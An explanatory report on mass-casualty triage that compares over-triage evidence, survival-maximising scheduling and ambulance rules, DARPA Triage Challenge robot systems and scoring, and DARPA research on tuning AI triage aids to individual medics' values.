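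In *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality?*, Hupert, Hollingsworth and Xiong (2007) used a simulation of hospitals after a disaster to challenge the claim that over-triage increases deaths. They found that it could raise deaths, lower them or do some of each, depending on its cause. Over-triage is harmful when it rises because more people with minor injuries arrive and compete for care. When it rises because there are fewer critical patients, more care is available for each of them. It can also rise because staff classify more people as critical, and so miss fewer of those who are. In every scenario, the number of critical patients relative to staffed treatment places affected deaths more than over-triage did.

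An invented example shows why capacity matters. Eight critical patients and many others reach a hospital together. Under a broad rule, staff mark all 8 critical patients as red, along with 8 people who are not critical. Under a strict rule, they mark only 4 non-critical people as red but miss 1 critical patient, who has to wait. Staff cannot yet tell which red patients are critical, so they fill the treatment bays from the red group at random.

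| Treatment bays | Critical patients left waiting, broad rule | Critical patients left waiting, strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 |

With 20 bays, the extra red patients do no harm and the strict rule is worse. With 10 bays, they do harm and the strict rule is better. With 4 bays, most critical patients wait under either rule, and more bays would help them more than better triage would.

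Armstrong, Hammond and colleagues, including Frykberg, defended the original claim in *Is Overtriage Associated With Increased Mortality? The Evidence Says "Yes"* (2008). They objected that casualties do not arrive in the orderly sequence the simulation assumed, and that few critical patients need the operating room it tied to each bay. They added that even the simulation linked over-triage to deaths when the number of minor injuries grew. But they conceded that hospitals had coped better with over-triage in four attacks between 2001 and 2007, and could not identify why. The improvement fits the simulation's emphasis on capacity but does not prove it right.

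Both sides' evidence is consistent with over-triage killing people when patients with less serious injuries fill places that critical patients need. The bombing data cannot show how often that happens. Frykberg's paper also cites an earlier simulation in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% made no difference to outcomes.

Sorting casualties repeatedly may reduce the harm without a stricter rule at the scene. Armstrong and colleagues note that hospital staff reassess casualties at each stage and correct earlier mistakes. *Triage and trauma workload in mass casualty* later described a computer model in which repeated triage that was 80% accurate let trauma teams cope for about as long as a single round of perfect triage, although the teams spent less time on each urgent patient.

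## What order saves the most lives when people get worse while they wait?

To decide which of two patients should go first, a planner can ask what each would lose by going second. Let S(t) be a person's chance of survival if treatment starts at time t, and let every treatment take the same time, s. One crew is free at time t, and two people, i and j, are next in the queue. If i goes first, the expected number of survivors from the pair is Sᵢ(t) + Sⱼ(t+s). If j goes first, it is Sⱼ(t) + Sᵢ(t+s). The first sum is larger when

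Sᵢ(t) − Sᵢ(t+s) > Sⱼ(t) − Sⱼ(t+s)

The left side is what i loses by waiting while the other is treated, and the right side is what j loses. Whoever would lose more should go first. The order makes no difference to the people behind them, because the two treatments take 2s either way.

In the earlier example with four patients and one crew, a ten-minute wait at the start would lower B's chance of survival by 6 percentage points, C's by 30 and D's by 5, and leave A's unchanged, so C goes first. Over the next ten minutes, B's chance would fall by 4 points and D's by 10, and A's would still not change, so D goes second. After that, waiting no longer lowers A's or B's chance, so their order doesn't matter. This order saved 2.69 patients on average, the most of any rule.

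The rule uses only urgency, so the order would not change if the crew underestimated someone's chances by the same amount at every moment. Small errors in the rate of decline often don't change it either. C would still go first unless the crew had underestimated D's ten-minute loss by more than 25 points.

### Why one step at a time can fail

A crew could apply the rule repeatedly, each time choosing whoever would lose most during the next treatment. This can go badly wrong, as with these three people.

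| Person | Treated first | Treated second | Treated third |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| W | 90% | 90% | 0% |
| Z | 90% | 80% | 80% |

At the start, waiting for one treatment would not lower X's or W's chance of survival but would lower Z's by 10 percentage points, so the crew treats Z first. It can then treat only one of X and W in time, which makes the expected number of survivors 0.9 + 0.9 + 0 = 1.8. The order X, W, Z would give 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6.

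The crew cannot find the mistake by swapping neighbouring patients in the order. Moving Z from first to second lowers the total from 1.8 to 1.7, but moving Z to third raises it to 2.6. The crew has to look two treatments ahead to see that X and W are about to lose all chance of survival.

Mills (2012), in *Patient Prioritization and Resource Allocation in Mass Casualty Incidents*, proves that if one group's chances of survival fall at least as fast as another's at every moment until the last patient has left the scene, that group should always be transported first. A group that declines faster only at the beginning may not deserve the first ambulances. The condition is harder to meet in a big disaster, because a longer operation gives the slower-declining group more time to start declining faster than the other.

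Without that condition, a planner needs to consider the whole queue. Even 20 patients have about 2.4 billion billion possible orders, too many to check one by one. But when all treatments take the same time, the planner only has to match people to time slots. Linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total within fixed limits, can find the best match in seconds.

### The Sacco Triage Method

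The Sacco Triage Method applies linear programming to mass-casualty events. The US company ThinkSharp sells it, and three of its staff describe it in *Application of a New Resource-Constrained Triage Method to Military-Age Victims* (Navin, Sacco and McGill, 2009). A responder gives each casualty 0 to 4 points each for breathing rate, pulse, and movement in response to a command or pain, for a total of 0 to 12. One table converts the total into a chance of survival, and another gives the predicted fall in the total for every half hour without treatment. The program then calculates how many casualties with each score to move in each period, given the available transport.

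Its order can differ sharply from that of START, which sends all "immediate" patients before any "delayed" ones. By the method's estimates, someone with a gunshot wound and a score of 7 has a 54% chance of survival now and 23% in half an hour. Someone with a score of 4 has a 13% chance, which falls to about 4%. The pairwise rule favours the first person, who would lose 31 percentage points by waiting, while the second would lose about 9. In the company's simulations, START classes the first person as delayed and the second as immediate, so it sends the second person first.

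Each simulation had 60 casualties. The table shows the expected number of survivors when half were immediate and half were delayed. START has a range because it does not rank patients within a category.

| Casualties moved per half hour | START | Best plan found by the program | Step-by-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.5 to 12.2 | 17.0 | 17.0 |
| 10 | 5.2 to 7.9 | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 0.8 to 4.3 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

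Treating all 60 at once would have saved 18.6. As transport became scarcer, START lost most of these survivors because it assigned vehicles to people who were unlikely to live.

Navin and colleagues also varied the mix of patients. Compared with the luckiest possible order under START, their method increased survivors by 27% to 43% with the most transport and by 61% to 429% with the least. The 429% increase is so large because START saved only 1.6 of 60 people in that case, while their method saved 8.4.

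The step-by-step rule in the last column chooses the person whose chance of survival will fall most in the next half hour, and it needs no computer at the scene. It matched the program's plan in 13 of 18 simulations and never fell more than 6% short. So the failure with X, W and Z is possible, but it was rare and mild with these survival curves.

### When urgent patients take longer to treat

If treatments differ in length, the planner has to compare how much each person would lose while the other is being treated. There is then a stronger reason to start with a patient who needs only a short operation, because the others wait less.

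Argon, Ziya and Righter (2007), in *Scheduling Impatient Jobs in a Clearing System with Insights on Patient Triage*, study this problem for a single operating room. The "impatient jobs" are patients who may die at any time before their operation starts. If the patients likely to die soonest also need the shortest operations, they should go first, no matter how many people are waiting. The problem is harder when the most urgent patients need the longest operations.

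Suppose urgent patients die at a rate of 0.3 an hour and need an hour of surgery, while the others die at 0.1 an hour and need 40 minutes. One of the paper's rules roughly estimates how many people would die during each operation by adding up the death rates of everyone left waiting and multiplying the sum by the length of the operation. It then picks the operation with the lower estimate.

| Patients waiting | Operate on an urgent patient | Operate on a less urgent patient | Choice |
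|---|---|---|---|
| 1 urgent, 1 less urgent | 0.1 × 1 hour = 0.1 | 0.3 × ⅔ hour = 0.2 | Urgent |
| 10 urgent, 10 less urgent | 3.7 × 1 hour = 3.7 | 3.9 × ⅔ hour = 2.6 | Less urgent |

With only two patients, the one more likely to die is treated first under the rule. With 20, the extra 20 minutes of surgery endangers 19 other people, and that outweighs the difference in risk between any two patients. Once the queue is short enough, urgent patients go first again.

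Argon and colleagues tested their rules on 5,000 random queues for each of five ranges of death rates. Always treating urgent patients first did worst when people were dying about as fast as the operating room could treat them. On average, it then got 18% fewer people into surgery alive than the best possible policy, and 57% fewer in the worst case. The rule in the table fell short of the best possible policy by only 0.05% on average.

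When people died slowly, urgent-first fell short by only 3% to 4%. In those conditions, a fixed ranking by death rate divided by treatment time did better than the new rule, even though the ranking didn't depend on how many people were waiting. A planner therefore gains most from taking the number of people waiting into account when the queue is long and people are dying fast.

The 18% comes from simulated queues and is not an estimate of what real hospitals lose. In every simulated queue, the urgent patients needed the longer operations, which is the worst case for urgent-first. The main model also counts everyone who reaches surgery alive as an equal success. Argon and colleagues say they wanted to provide general insights, not policies ready for use.

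### How scarce ambulances change the order

In *Resource-Based Patient Prioritization in Mass-Casualty Incidents*, Mills, Argon and Ziya looked for a rule that would keep START's familiar categories. They assume that immediate patients' chances of survival fall quickly at first and then have little further to fall, while delayed patients' chances hold steady for a while and then fall steeply. At some point, which can be called the crossover, delayed patients' chances start to fall faster than those of immediate patients.

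Mills proves that the best plan under these conditions moves all the delayed patients in one unbroken block. Ambulances take immediate patients until the block begins, and return for any who are left when it ends. A quick version of the rule, which performed well in his simulations, centres the block on the crossover:

start of block = crossover time − ½ × (delayed patients × round-trip time ÷ ambulances)

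If the result is zero or less, the delayed patients go first. If all the immediate patients have left before the block is due to begin, the order is the same as START's.

An example incident has 20 immediate and 10 delayed patients and a 30-minute round trip to hospital. The crossover is at 35 minutes, as in the middle scenario of Mills's five.

| Ambulances | Time to move all delayed patients | Result of the formula | Order |
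|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 min | 30 min | All immediate patients, then delayed |
| 10 | 30 min | 20 min | Immediate for 20 min, then delayed, then the remaining immediate |
| 5 | 60 min | 5 min | Immediate for 5 min, then delayed, then the remaining immediate |
| 3 | 100 min | −15 min | All delayed patients, then immediate |

More delayed patients have the same effect as fewer ambulances. More immediate patients can turn START's order into a mixed one, but once the order is mixed, adding more of them doesn't change when the block begins.

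In the last row, responders following the rule with three ambulances would leave 20 people in immediate danger at the scene for 100 minutes while they moved others who looked less ill.

Mills compared the quick rule with START in 7,500 simulated incidents of 50 patients each. The table shows the average fall in the death rate among immediate and delayed patients, in percentage points.

| Scenario | 5 ambulances | 10 ambulances | 15 ambulances |
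|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest chances of survival) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 6.2 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 6.8 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 (highest chances of survival) | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rule helps most when ambulances are scarce and injuries are moderately severe. In the first scenario, so few people can survive that the order hardly matters. In the last scenario, delayed patients can safely wait while a reasonably large fleet moves everyone else. Reversing START by always taking delayed patients first worked about as well as the new rule in the first two scenarios. In the mildest scenario, it led to death rates up to 3.3 points higher on average, so a service could not safely adopt the reverse order for every disaster.

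Much of the difference between these gains and the Sacco method's 429% comes from the choice of measure. In the Sacco simulations with equal numbers of immediate and delayed patients, the death rate fell by 8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with START's best-case order. That is still more than Mills found, but the gap is much smaller than it appears from the percentages.

### Where the survival curves come from

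All these gains depend on estimates of how fast people get worse without help. The Sacco method's estimates of a casualty's initial chance of survival have good support. For gunshot wounds, they come from the records of 4,156 trauma-centre patients, and about 94% of the time, a patient who survived had a higher predicted chance than one who died. But these patients were treated in hospital, so their records do not show what would have happened if they had waited for hours.

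Navin and colleagues asked 11 trauma-care experts to predict how each score would change every half hour over six hours. The experts gave their reasons, saw each other's anonymous answers and then estimated again. The researchers used the median of the second-round estimates.

The pairwise rule depends entirely on this weaker set of estimates. In the panel's figures for gunshot wounds, a casualty with a score of 7 drops to 5 within half an hour, while one with a score of 8 stays at 8 for an hour. So a one-point difference, perhaps from a slightly faster pulse, separates a casualty at the front of the queue from one with no immediate need to be moved. The company smoothed the figures before using them, which should reduce the jump but does not make the estimates more accurate.

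The experts also estimated how patients would fare while waiting at a combat hospital with modest treatment. For patients with a score of 7 or less, they gave the same estimates as for people left at the scene with almost no care. Modest treatment may make no difference to people this badly injured, or the experts may have had too little experience with untreated patients to tell the two situations apart.

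Mills built his curves from the Sacco group's earlier estimates for penetrating wounds, so his results are not independent confirmation. He combined those estimates with one emergency physician's estimates of how START would class patients with each score. In each set of simulations, the researchers used essentially the same curves to choose the order and to count the survivors. The gains therefore show what a planner could achieve with better knowledge of how patients decline than anyone would have at a real disaster.

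### What happens when the curves are wrong

Mills tested this by randomly changing the parameters of the survival curves by up to 10% without adjusting his rule. The average gains barely changed, and the rule did significantly worse than START in only 2 of the 7,500 incidents. With changes of up to 20%, it did significantly worse in 82. A simpler version, which chooses one fixed order for the whole incident, did significantly worse in 203 incidents with changes of up to 10% and in 281 with changes of up to 20%. An error in the crossover time moves the start of the block by a few minutes under the main rule, but it can reverse the entire order under the simpler one.

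The rule also worked well when responders made sorting mistakes. Mills assumed that they would class 60% of delayed patients as immediate and 5% of immediate patients as delayed. With five ambulances in the fourth scenario, the average gain fell only from 6.8 points to 6.0. However, he also assumed that a second assessment after 40 minutes would correct every mistake among those still waiting, which is optimistic given how often triage charts misclassify people.

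Errors of 10% or 20% may also be too small to be a good test. Across Mills's five scenarios, the crossover comes between 8 and 71 minutes after the start. In the incident with 10 ambulances described above, responders would move all the delayed patients first if the crossover came at 8 minutes. If it came at 71 minutes, they would take immediate patients for 56 of the 60 minutes needed to clear them, which is almost START's order. A responder who misjudged how severe the incident was could therefore choose nearly the opposite of the best order.

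The general finding is better supported than any particular switching time. If transport is scarce enough and some delayed patients are about to decline steeply, more people will die if responders keep sending immediate patients first. But responders would need much better evidence about how patients decline without treatment to know when a real incident had reached that point.

### Why responders have kept simpler rules

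Critics of the Sacco method doubted that responders could collect and transmit the scores in time. Mills cites a review of the response to one bridge collapse, which said the method would not have helped because nobody would have entered any data before the ambulances left. Paramedics there believed they could sort people quickly without even a simple triage tool.

The plan can also be hard to follow. In one published example, the best order of scores was 6, 8, 7, 4, 3, 4, 2, 3, with some scores returning to the front of the queue later. A paramedic cannot easily check such an order or explain it to a casualty who has been passed over. Adopting the method would also mean retraining crews who already know START, and neighbouring services might struggle to work together if only some switched.

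Commercial interest has added to the suspicion. Mills quotes a 2010 paper noting that ThinkSharp's principals had funded and written every published article on the method. The results could still be right, but a service deciding whether to retrain its crews would reasonably want an independent test.

The step-by-step version addresses the complaint about computers because crews could carry its rules on a card, but they would still have to learn the 13 scores. Mills's rule keeps the familiar categories and needs only the number of patients, the number of ambulances, the round-trip time and an estimated crossover. *ReSTART* (2014), a paper in a journal for special-operations medics, also presents a simplified version with a fixed order. Responders would still have to accept leaving the people most visibly in danger until later, based on a curve that nobody has measured directly.

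### A logic program for evacuation aircraft

A more recent military system is designed to make the computer's reasoning easier to inspect. *Reasoning about Medical Triage Optimization with Logic Programming* (Chapman, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes this system, which is an addition to GuardianTwin, a platform for planning medical evacuations. It decides which casualties to evacuate and assigns each one an aircraft and a hospital. Written rules set up the problem, for example by specifying which injury score to use when vital signs are missing. A separate solver finds the best assignment, and the program turns the answer back into facts that the rules can use.

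Officers can choose to favour severely injured casualties or, as US military doctors did with penicillin in 1943, those who can soon return to duty. Either way, the program counts how many people get out and subtracts travel time. It can compare the plans from both options, and relax a limit if no plan satisfies it. In tests, the solver took about 6 milliseconds and the logical reasoning took 3 to 5 seconds.

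The system gives each casualty a deadline by which an aircraft must arrive, instead of a survival curve. This is easier to explain, but apart from a penalty on travel time, it treats arriving one minute before the deadline as just as good as arriving an hour before. The planner still has the problem of estimating how long an untreated person can survive.

Chapman and colleagues tested the system on 250 synthetic incidents, each with 25 casualties. The plans that favoured severity or return to duty evacuated, on average, more than twice as many people as two simpler methods, one choosing casualties at random and the other by severity. But both simpler methods assigned aircraft at random, so much of the gain may come from matching aircraft to casualties sensibly. A fairer comparison would send the nearest suitable aircraft to the most severely injured person. The researchers also claim a 35.75%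 reduction in casualties, but their experimental results cover evacuations and triage scores, and they do not show how they calculated that figure.

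## What do rescue robots decide, and how well?

All the rules so far assume that rescuers know where the casualties are. After a building collapses, they often don't, and robots may be able to help find people. The search route partly determines who gets help in time, although *Collaborative Multi-Robot Systems for Search and Rescue* (2020), a survey of the field, describes triage as a step after rescuers have found the victims.

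Suppose a robot can first search a car park with 10 injured people, one of them critical, or a collapsed shop with four, two of them critical. Each search takes 10 minutes, and every 10 minutes of delay lowers a critical person's chance of survival by 20 percentage points. Searching the car park first delays help for the two critical people in the shop, which reduces expected survivors by 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. Searching the shop first delays help for only one critical person, so the reduction is 0.2. But a team that judged itself by how many people it found in the first 10 minutes would choose the car park. If the shop took 20 minutes to search, the reduction would be 0.4 in either order.

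A robot's route can also act as a triage rule that nobody chose. A drone finds people lying in the open before people under a roof, and a ground robot that always goes to the nearest casualty reaches those near the entrance first. This is like first-come, first-served, except that a person's place in the queue depends on their location.

### How robot teams divide the work

Drones cover large areas quickly, but their flight times are short, and camera motion can mask the small chest movements that reveal breathing trouble. Ground robots can get closer and carry more sensors, but debris blocks their way and reaching each person takes time.

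*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both. It belongs to Team Chiron, a collaboration between the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and Lockheed Martin. Two drones with ordinary and thermal cameras look for people and for signs of bleeding. Three four-legged robots search on the ground and examine casualties with radar, microphones and several kinds of camera. The University of Pennsylvania's *Autonomous Search-and-Triage Robots for the DARPA Triage Challenge* describes much the same division of labour.

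Once the drones have put several casualties on a map, a program has to decide which ground robot goes to whom. One standard method is an auction. Each free robot calculates a bid for each casualty, such as its travel time. The robot with the lowest bid goes to that casualty, and the program repeats the auction with the remaining robots and casualties. The table gives invented travel times for two robots and three casualties.

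| Casualty | Drone's view | Robot 1 | Robot 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Waving | 1 min | 4 min |
| Q | Lying still | 3 min | 5 min |
| T | Lying still | 6 min | 7 min |

Robot 1 has the lowest bid, for P, and goes there. Robot 2 then goes to Q, and T waits. If the program instead divides the travel time by four for anyone lying still, Robot 1's bid for Q falls to 0.75, the lowest of all, so it goes to Q. Robot 2 bids 4 for P and 1.75 for T, so it goes to T, and P waits. Dividing by four puts people who lie still first, as SALT does, so it is a triage rule even though it is part of the routing software.

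The system also has to work out which sightings are of the same person. Chiron's software merges observations from the drones and ground robots before it assesses anyone. If it recorded two people lying side by side as one, the second would be missing from the map.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

Much of the public evidence on these systems comes from the DARPA Triage Challenge, which held one event a year from 2024 to 2026. Robot teams had to find actors and mannequins with simulated injuries, assess them without contact, and report the results. A parallel contest tested software that predicts which patients will need life-saving treatment.

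The first event took place in Georgia in September 2024, with three courses that represented a battlefield, a convoy ambush and a plane crash. According to *DARPA Triage Challenge*, a presentation by programme manager Pamplin, each course had 9 to 18 casualties, who stayed still and well apart in daylight, and teams could steer their robots by remote control.

The leaderboard in DARPA's *Three Years, Three Events* shows that 13 of the 33 runs scored zero. DART, the team from the research organisation Battelle, won with 92.5 points. For 10 of the 11 teams, the final score is the average of their two best runs, so it leaves out their worst run, which an emergency service could not do. Chiron scored 71, 53 and, after a hardware failure, 28. It finished fourth with 62 points, but its average over all three runs was about 51.

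### Filling in missing readings

Chiron's separate detection programs often produced no reading. They checked each casualty for nine findings: severe bleeding, breathing trouble, injuries to four parts of the body, and responses of the eyes, voice and limbs. In the two runs that Rusiecki and colleagues analysed, the programs reported only 55 of the 180 possible findings across 20 casualties.

To fill the gaps, the team used a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked conditions with a table of probabilities for each link. No suitable data existed to train it, so three experts in emergency medicine described the links in words and the engineers converted the descriptions into probabilities. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) reports that a strong causal link became a probability of 0.8 to 0.95 and a moderate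 one 0.4 to 0.6. For example, the team put the chance that someone with a head wound has closed eyes at 0.7.

One link in the network connects amputation to severe bleeding. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of people with an amputated leg are bleeding severely, compared with 20% of other casualties. If the camera detects an amputation and the blood detector gives no reading, the network estimates a 90% chance of severe bleeding.

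If the blood detector does work and reports no blood, the answer depends on how reliable it is. Suppose it catches 80% of severe bleeds and raises a false alarm for 20% of other people. The chance that the amputee is bleeding severely despite the negative reading is

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

For someone without an amputation, the same reading would leave a chance of about 6%, so a medic should still hurry to the amputee.

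The two papers disagree about whether Chiron's network could overrule a sensor in this way. The 2026 paper says the network treats readings as uncertain, but the 2025 paper says it treats them as certain, because the detection programs came from separate groups and gave no measure of confidence. If the 2025 paper is right, the network would accept a false "no blood" reading whatever the camera found.

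| | Sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Findings reported, out of 180 | 55 | 171 |
| Correct | 25 | 96 |
| Wrong | 30 | 75 |

The network nearly quadrupled the number of correct findings but also more than doubled the number of wrong ones, and only 56% of what it reported was correct. All of the improvement could have come from filling blanks, because for each of the nine findings, the number of correct answers rose by no more than the total number of answers. If the network did not change the sensors' own readings, about 61% of the answers it added were correct.

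Some of those answers may have been easy to get right. The sensors provided no data on head wounds, but the network gave an answer for 19 casualties and was right about 15. It may have inferred the wounds from other signs, but if few casualties had head wounds, a program that always answered "normal" would also have done well. Rusiecki and colleagues compared the network with random guessing, which is a weaker test than comparing it with such a program.

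The 2024 rules didn't penalise wrong answers, so a guess could only raise the score. At a real disaster, a casualty could die if a medic mistook a guess of "no severe bleeding" for a sensor observation and walked past. A display that marked which findings the network had inferred would reduce that danger. The robots never found the twentieth casualty, so the network couldn't help that person.

### Darkness and penalties

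The second event, in September and October 2025, was harder. Each course had 18 to 30 casualties. Some walked around, some lay partly under rubble, and some got better or worse during the run. One course represented the crash of a C-130 military transport plane and the other a night ambush, with smoke and other obstructions. The table shows the six highest-scoring teams of 2025. Scores from the two years are on different scales.

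| Team | 2024 score | 2025, crash | 2025, night | 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART | 92.5 | 536 | 192 | 728 |
| RoboScout | 73.0 | 383 | 247 | 630 |
| Coordinated Robotics | 84.0 | 267 | 279 | 546 |
| PRONTO | 30.5 | 321 | 162 | 483 |
| UAS-DTU | 40.5 | 109 | 278 | 387 |
| Chiron | 62.0 | 176 | 181 | 357 |

DART won again, but it came fourth on the night course, so a team's result in one kind of disaster is a poor predictor of its result in another. The University of Maryland's RoboScout came second overall and won an award for finding the most casualties, according to the university's *UMD's Team RoboScout Delivers Again*. Finding people was not enough to win, because a correct location earned only 5 of the 25 basic points available for each casualty.

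The scoring rules in DARPA's *Systems Competition* now penalised mistakes. A correct answer about severe bleeding earned 4 points and a wrong one lost 2. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is 4p − 2(1 − p) = 6p − 2, which is positive when p is above 1/3. Tossing a coin would still have earned 1 point on average. The penalty was larger relative to the reward for alertness, where a right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 2. Under that rule, Chiron's 2024 alertness findings, 23 right and 34 wrong, would have lost it 22 points.

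The scoring rules also treated a missed bleed the same as a false alarm. Planners usually accept far more over-triage than under-triage, but these rules gave teams no reason to be cautious. A robot that estimated a 45% chance of severe bleeding would have scored higher on average by reporting "absent", even though most medics would want to check that casualty.

The re-triage rules had a similar gap. Teams could earn points for noticing that a casualty's condition had changed, but only if their first assessment was correct. A robot that went back and corrected its own mistake earned nothing, although catching mistakes is one of the main reasons to reassess people.

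Better sensors would help, but the parallel contest suggests that a robot that could measure pulse and breathing perfectly from a distance would still make many mistakes if it couldn't find the wound. In 2025, nine teams tried to predict which hospital patients would need particular life-saving treatments. Pamplin reports their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates for patients who needed the treatment and those who did not, so guessing scores 50%. With vital signs alone, three teams passed 70% for predicting who needed bleeding control, and none passed 80%. One team passed 80% when the data also included injury details, laboratory results and other records.

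### The final in Texas

The final took place from 5 to 13 November 2026 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. Up to 12 teams first took four tests, or "gates", which DARPA scored from 0 to 100.

1. Finding: robots had 15 minutes to locate as many casualties as possible. Early finds earned more, and reporting a casualty where there was none lowered the score.
2. Rapid triage: robots received the casualties' positions and had five minutes to identify the severely injured.
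3. Detailed assessment: robots reported injuries, alertness and priority for evacuation.
4. Vital signs: robots measured heart and breathing rates in an optional test.

Testing each step separately shows where a system fails. A poor result in 2024 could have meant that the robots did not find people or that they misjudged the people they found.

The best teams then worked with medics, and DARPA cut the field to four teams and then two. Violante (2026) reports in *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot* that RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize. In the final scenario, a tornado had just hit an open-air market, and the 54 casualties were in collapsed buildings, basements and cars, on the ground, or walking around asking for help. RoboScout used custom-built drones and three four-legged Spot robots from Boston Dynamics.

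The robots started five minutes before the medics, who looked at the robots' reports before they began triage.

### What the final score valued

DARPA combined five measures into one score for medics and machines together.

| Measure | Weight |
|---|---|
| Severely injured casualties whom medics treated before they "expired" | 20% |
| Fast, accurate location by machines | 25% |
| Fast, accurate first triage by machines | 25% |
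| Correct evacuation priority after assessment and treatment | 15% |
| Correct choice of casualties for the first evacuation vehicles | 15% |

Teams also received 15 extra points if their machines worked autonomously for at least 60% of the scenario.

The first measure comes close to the principle of saving the most lives, because every severely injured person counts equally and treatment has to come in time. But it makes up only a fifth of the score, while half depends on how well the machines find and classify people. This weighting makes sense for a competition meant to improve machines, though it would be a strange way to judge a rescue.

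If each measure runs from 0 to 100, treating every severely injured casualty instead of a quarter of them adds 0.2 × 75 = 15 points, the same as the autonomy bonus. Two teams that did equally well on the other four measures would then tie if one treated all of these casualties and the other treated a quarter of them autonomously. A gap that large is unlikely, because a team that finds and classifies people quickly will usually treat more of them. Rewarding autonomy makes sense, since a robot that needs constant steering occupies someone who could be helping casualties, but 15 points is a lot to give for it.

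The score also leaves out some things that matter to casualties. Treatment before the deadline counts in full, whether or not it changes the person's chances, so the first measure tracks severity and time but not savability. None of the five measures gives credit for comforting someone who is dying. A person in a basement counts the same as a person in the open but takes longer to reach, so a team short of time would score best by leaving basements until last. People in hard-to-reach places could object to that policy for the same reason as Taurek's southern islanders.

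The score also does not compare the rob​ot teams with medics working alone, so RoboScout's win shows that it did better than the other teams under these rules, but not how many more people the medics reached because of the robots. To measure that, DARPA could run the same scenario with similar teams of medics, some with robots and some without. DARPA would need to handle the robots' five-minute head start carefully, because medics at a real disaster would not normally wait for robots to go first.

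### From staged disasters to real ones

Rescuers have used robots at disasters for a quarter of a century, mostly as remote cameras. In September 2001, operators sent small tracked robots into the rubble of the World Trade Center, where they found human remains but no survivors. In 2013, Canadian police used a drone with a thermal camera to find an injured driver who had wandered away from his crashed car on a cold night. In both cases, people used the machines to search and made the decisions about care themselves.

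Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security brought responders to El Paso, Texas, to assess a robot based on Spot. Responders can steer it into a dangerous area and look around through its cameras from a distance. The programme's manager, Byung Hee Kim, gives the example of bomb technicians investigating a place where sending a person would be an unnecessary risk. The robot could help responders find casualties, but it does not rank them by priority.

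Developers want triage robots to do more because responders are scarce. Kimberly Elenberg of Team Chiron said, "We simply do not have enough responders for mass-casualty incidents," according to eWeek's *Inside DARPA's High-Stakes Challenge to Build Life-Saving Robots*. She wants robots to show where people are, who is most at risk and how responders can reach them.

This would help more in disasters where people are spread over a wide area, out of sight, or somewhere too dangerous for responders to enter. Both of Chiron's papers open with the Boston Marathon bombing as an example of responders facing too many casualties at once, but it is a weak case for robots because help was plentiful and the casualties were in plain view.

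Real scenes also differ from DARPA's courses. In all three years, the casualties on the courses responded to spoken prompts, but real ones may be deaf or frightened, or may speak another language. The 2025 event excluded extreme temperatures, tremors and hazardous materials, and did not focus on robot mobility. Each run lasted less than half an hour, which was too short to test how the robots would perform over a night of searching.

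Medics have had some chance to shape the designs. In 2025, RoboScout was one of four teams that tried out their systems with US Army medics, separately from the main competition. The medics used a phone app to track the casualties the drones had found, and the Spot robots carried speakers and microphones so that they could call out to the medics and pick up their replies. DARPA (2025) described it as the first time that medics and the competition's robot teams had worked together to identify casualties in real time. (Another DARPA programme, In the Moment, studies whether people delegate more readily to AI that is aligned with an individual human.)

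The biggest change these systems could bring is to who gets a hands-on examination. Pamplin's presentation lists hands-on evaluation of "all casualties" as current practice and of "priority casualties" as the goal. Narrowing it this way would give medics much more time for the people most in danger, but it would remove the examination that might catch a robot's mistake. If the robot missed a wound and ranked someone low, no medic would be due to look at that person until everyone ranked higher had been seen.

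## Whose values does the machine apply when medicine does not settle the choice?

A robot that found every casualty and measured every pulse correctly would still face choices that medical facts do not settle. *ALIGN* (2025), a paper on software for steering a language model's decisions, includes a test case in which a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief both need treatment. When the researchers told the model to give great weight to "moral desert", meaning what people deserve, it changed its choice and gave priority to the person who had intervened, although neither person's injuries had changed.

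DARPA's In the Moment programme would match such settings to the medic who hands over the decision.

### How In the Moment copies a medic

Researchers first give the medic written scenarios in which each answer shows more or less of some trait. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) describes an early set of these scenarios, with traits drawn from earlier research and interviews with triage experts. They included risk aversion and fairness as well as moral desert. A later evaluation, which McVay, de Visser and colleagues present in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four traits:

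- Merit focus: how far the medic ranks patients by their moral responsibility for the situation.
- Affiliation focus: how far the medic favours patients with closer ties to the medic's own unit.
- Personal safety: how far the medic puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- Search or stay: how far the medic favours looking for more casualties over treating the ones already found.

Developers then tune an algorithm to the medic's scores. The US software company Kitware explains its method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses a trait, and the system uses simple arithmetic to pick the option whose rating is closest to the medic's. The table shows invented ratings, from 0 to 1, for the thief case and two medics.

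| Option | Merit rating | Distance from a medic at 0.8 | Distance from a medic at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person who intervened goes first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Thief goes first | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The first medic's algorithm would prioritize the person who intervened, and the second medic's would prioritize the thief. The formula does not account for the patients' chances of survival unless one of the traits happens to reflect them.

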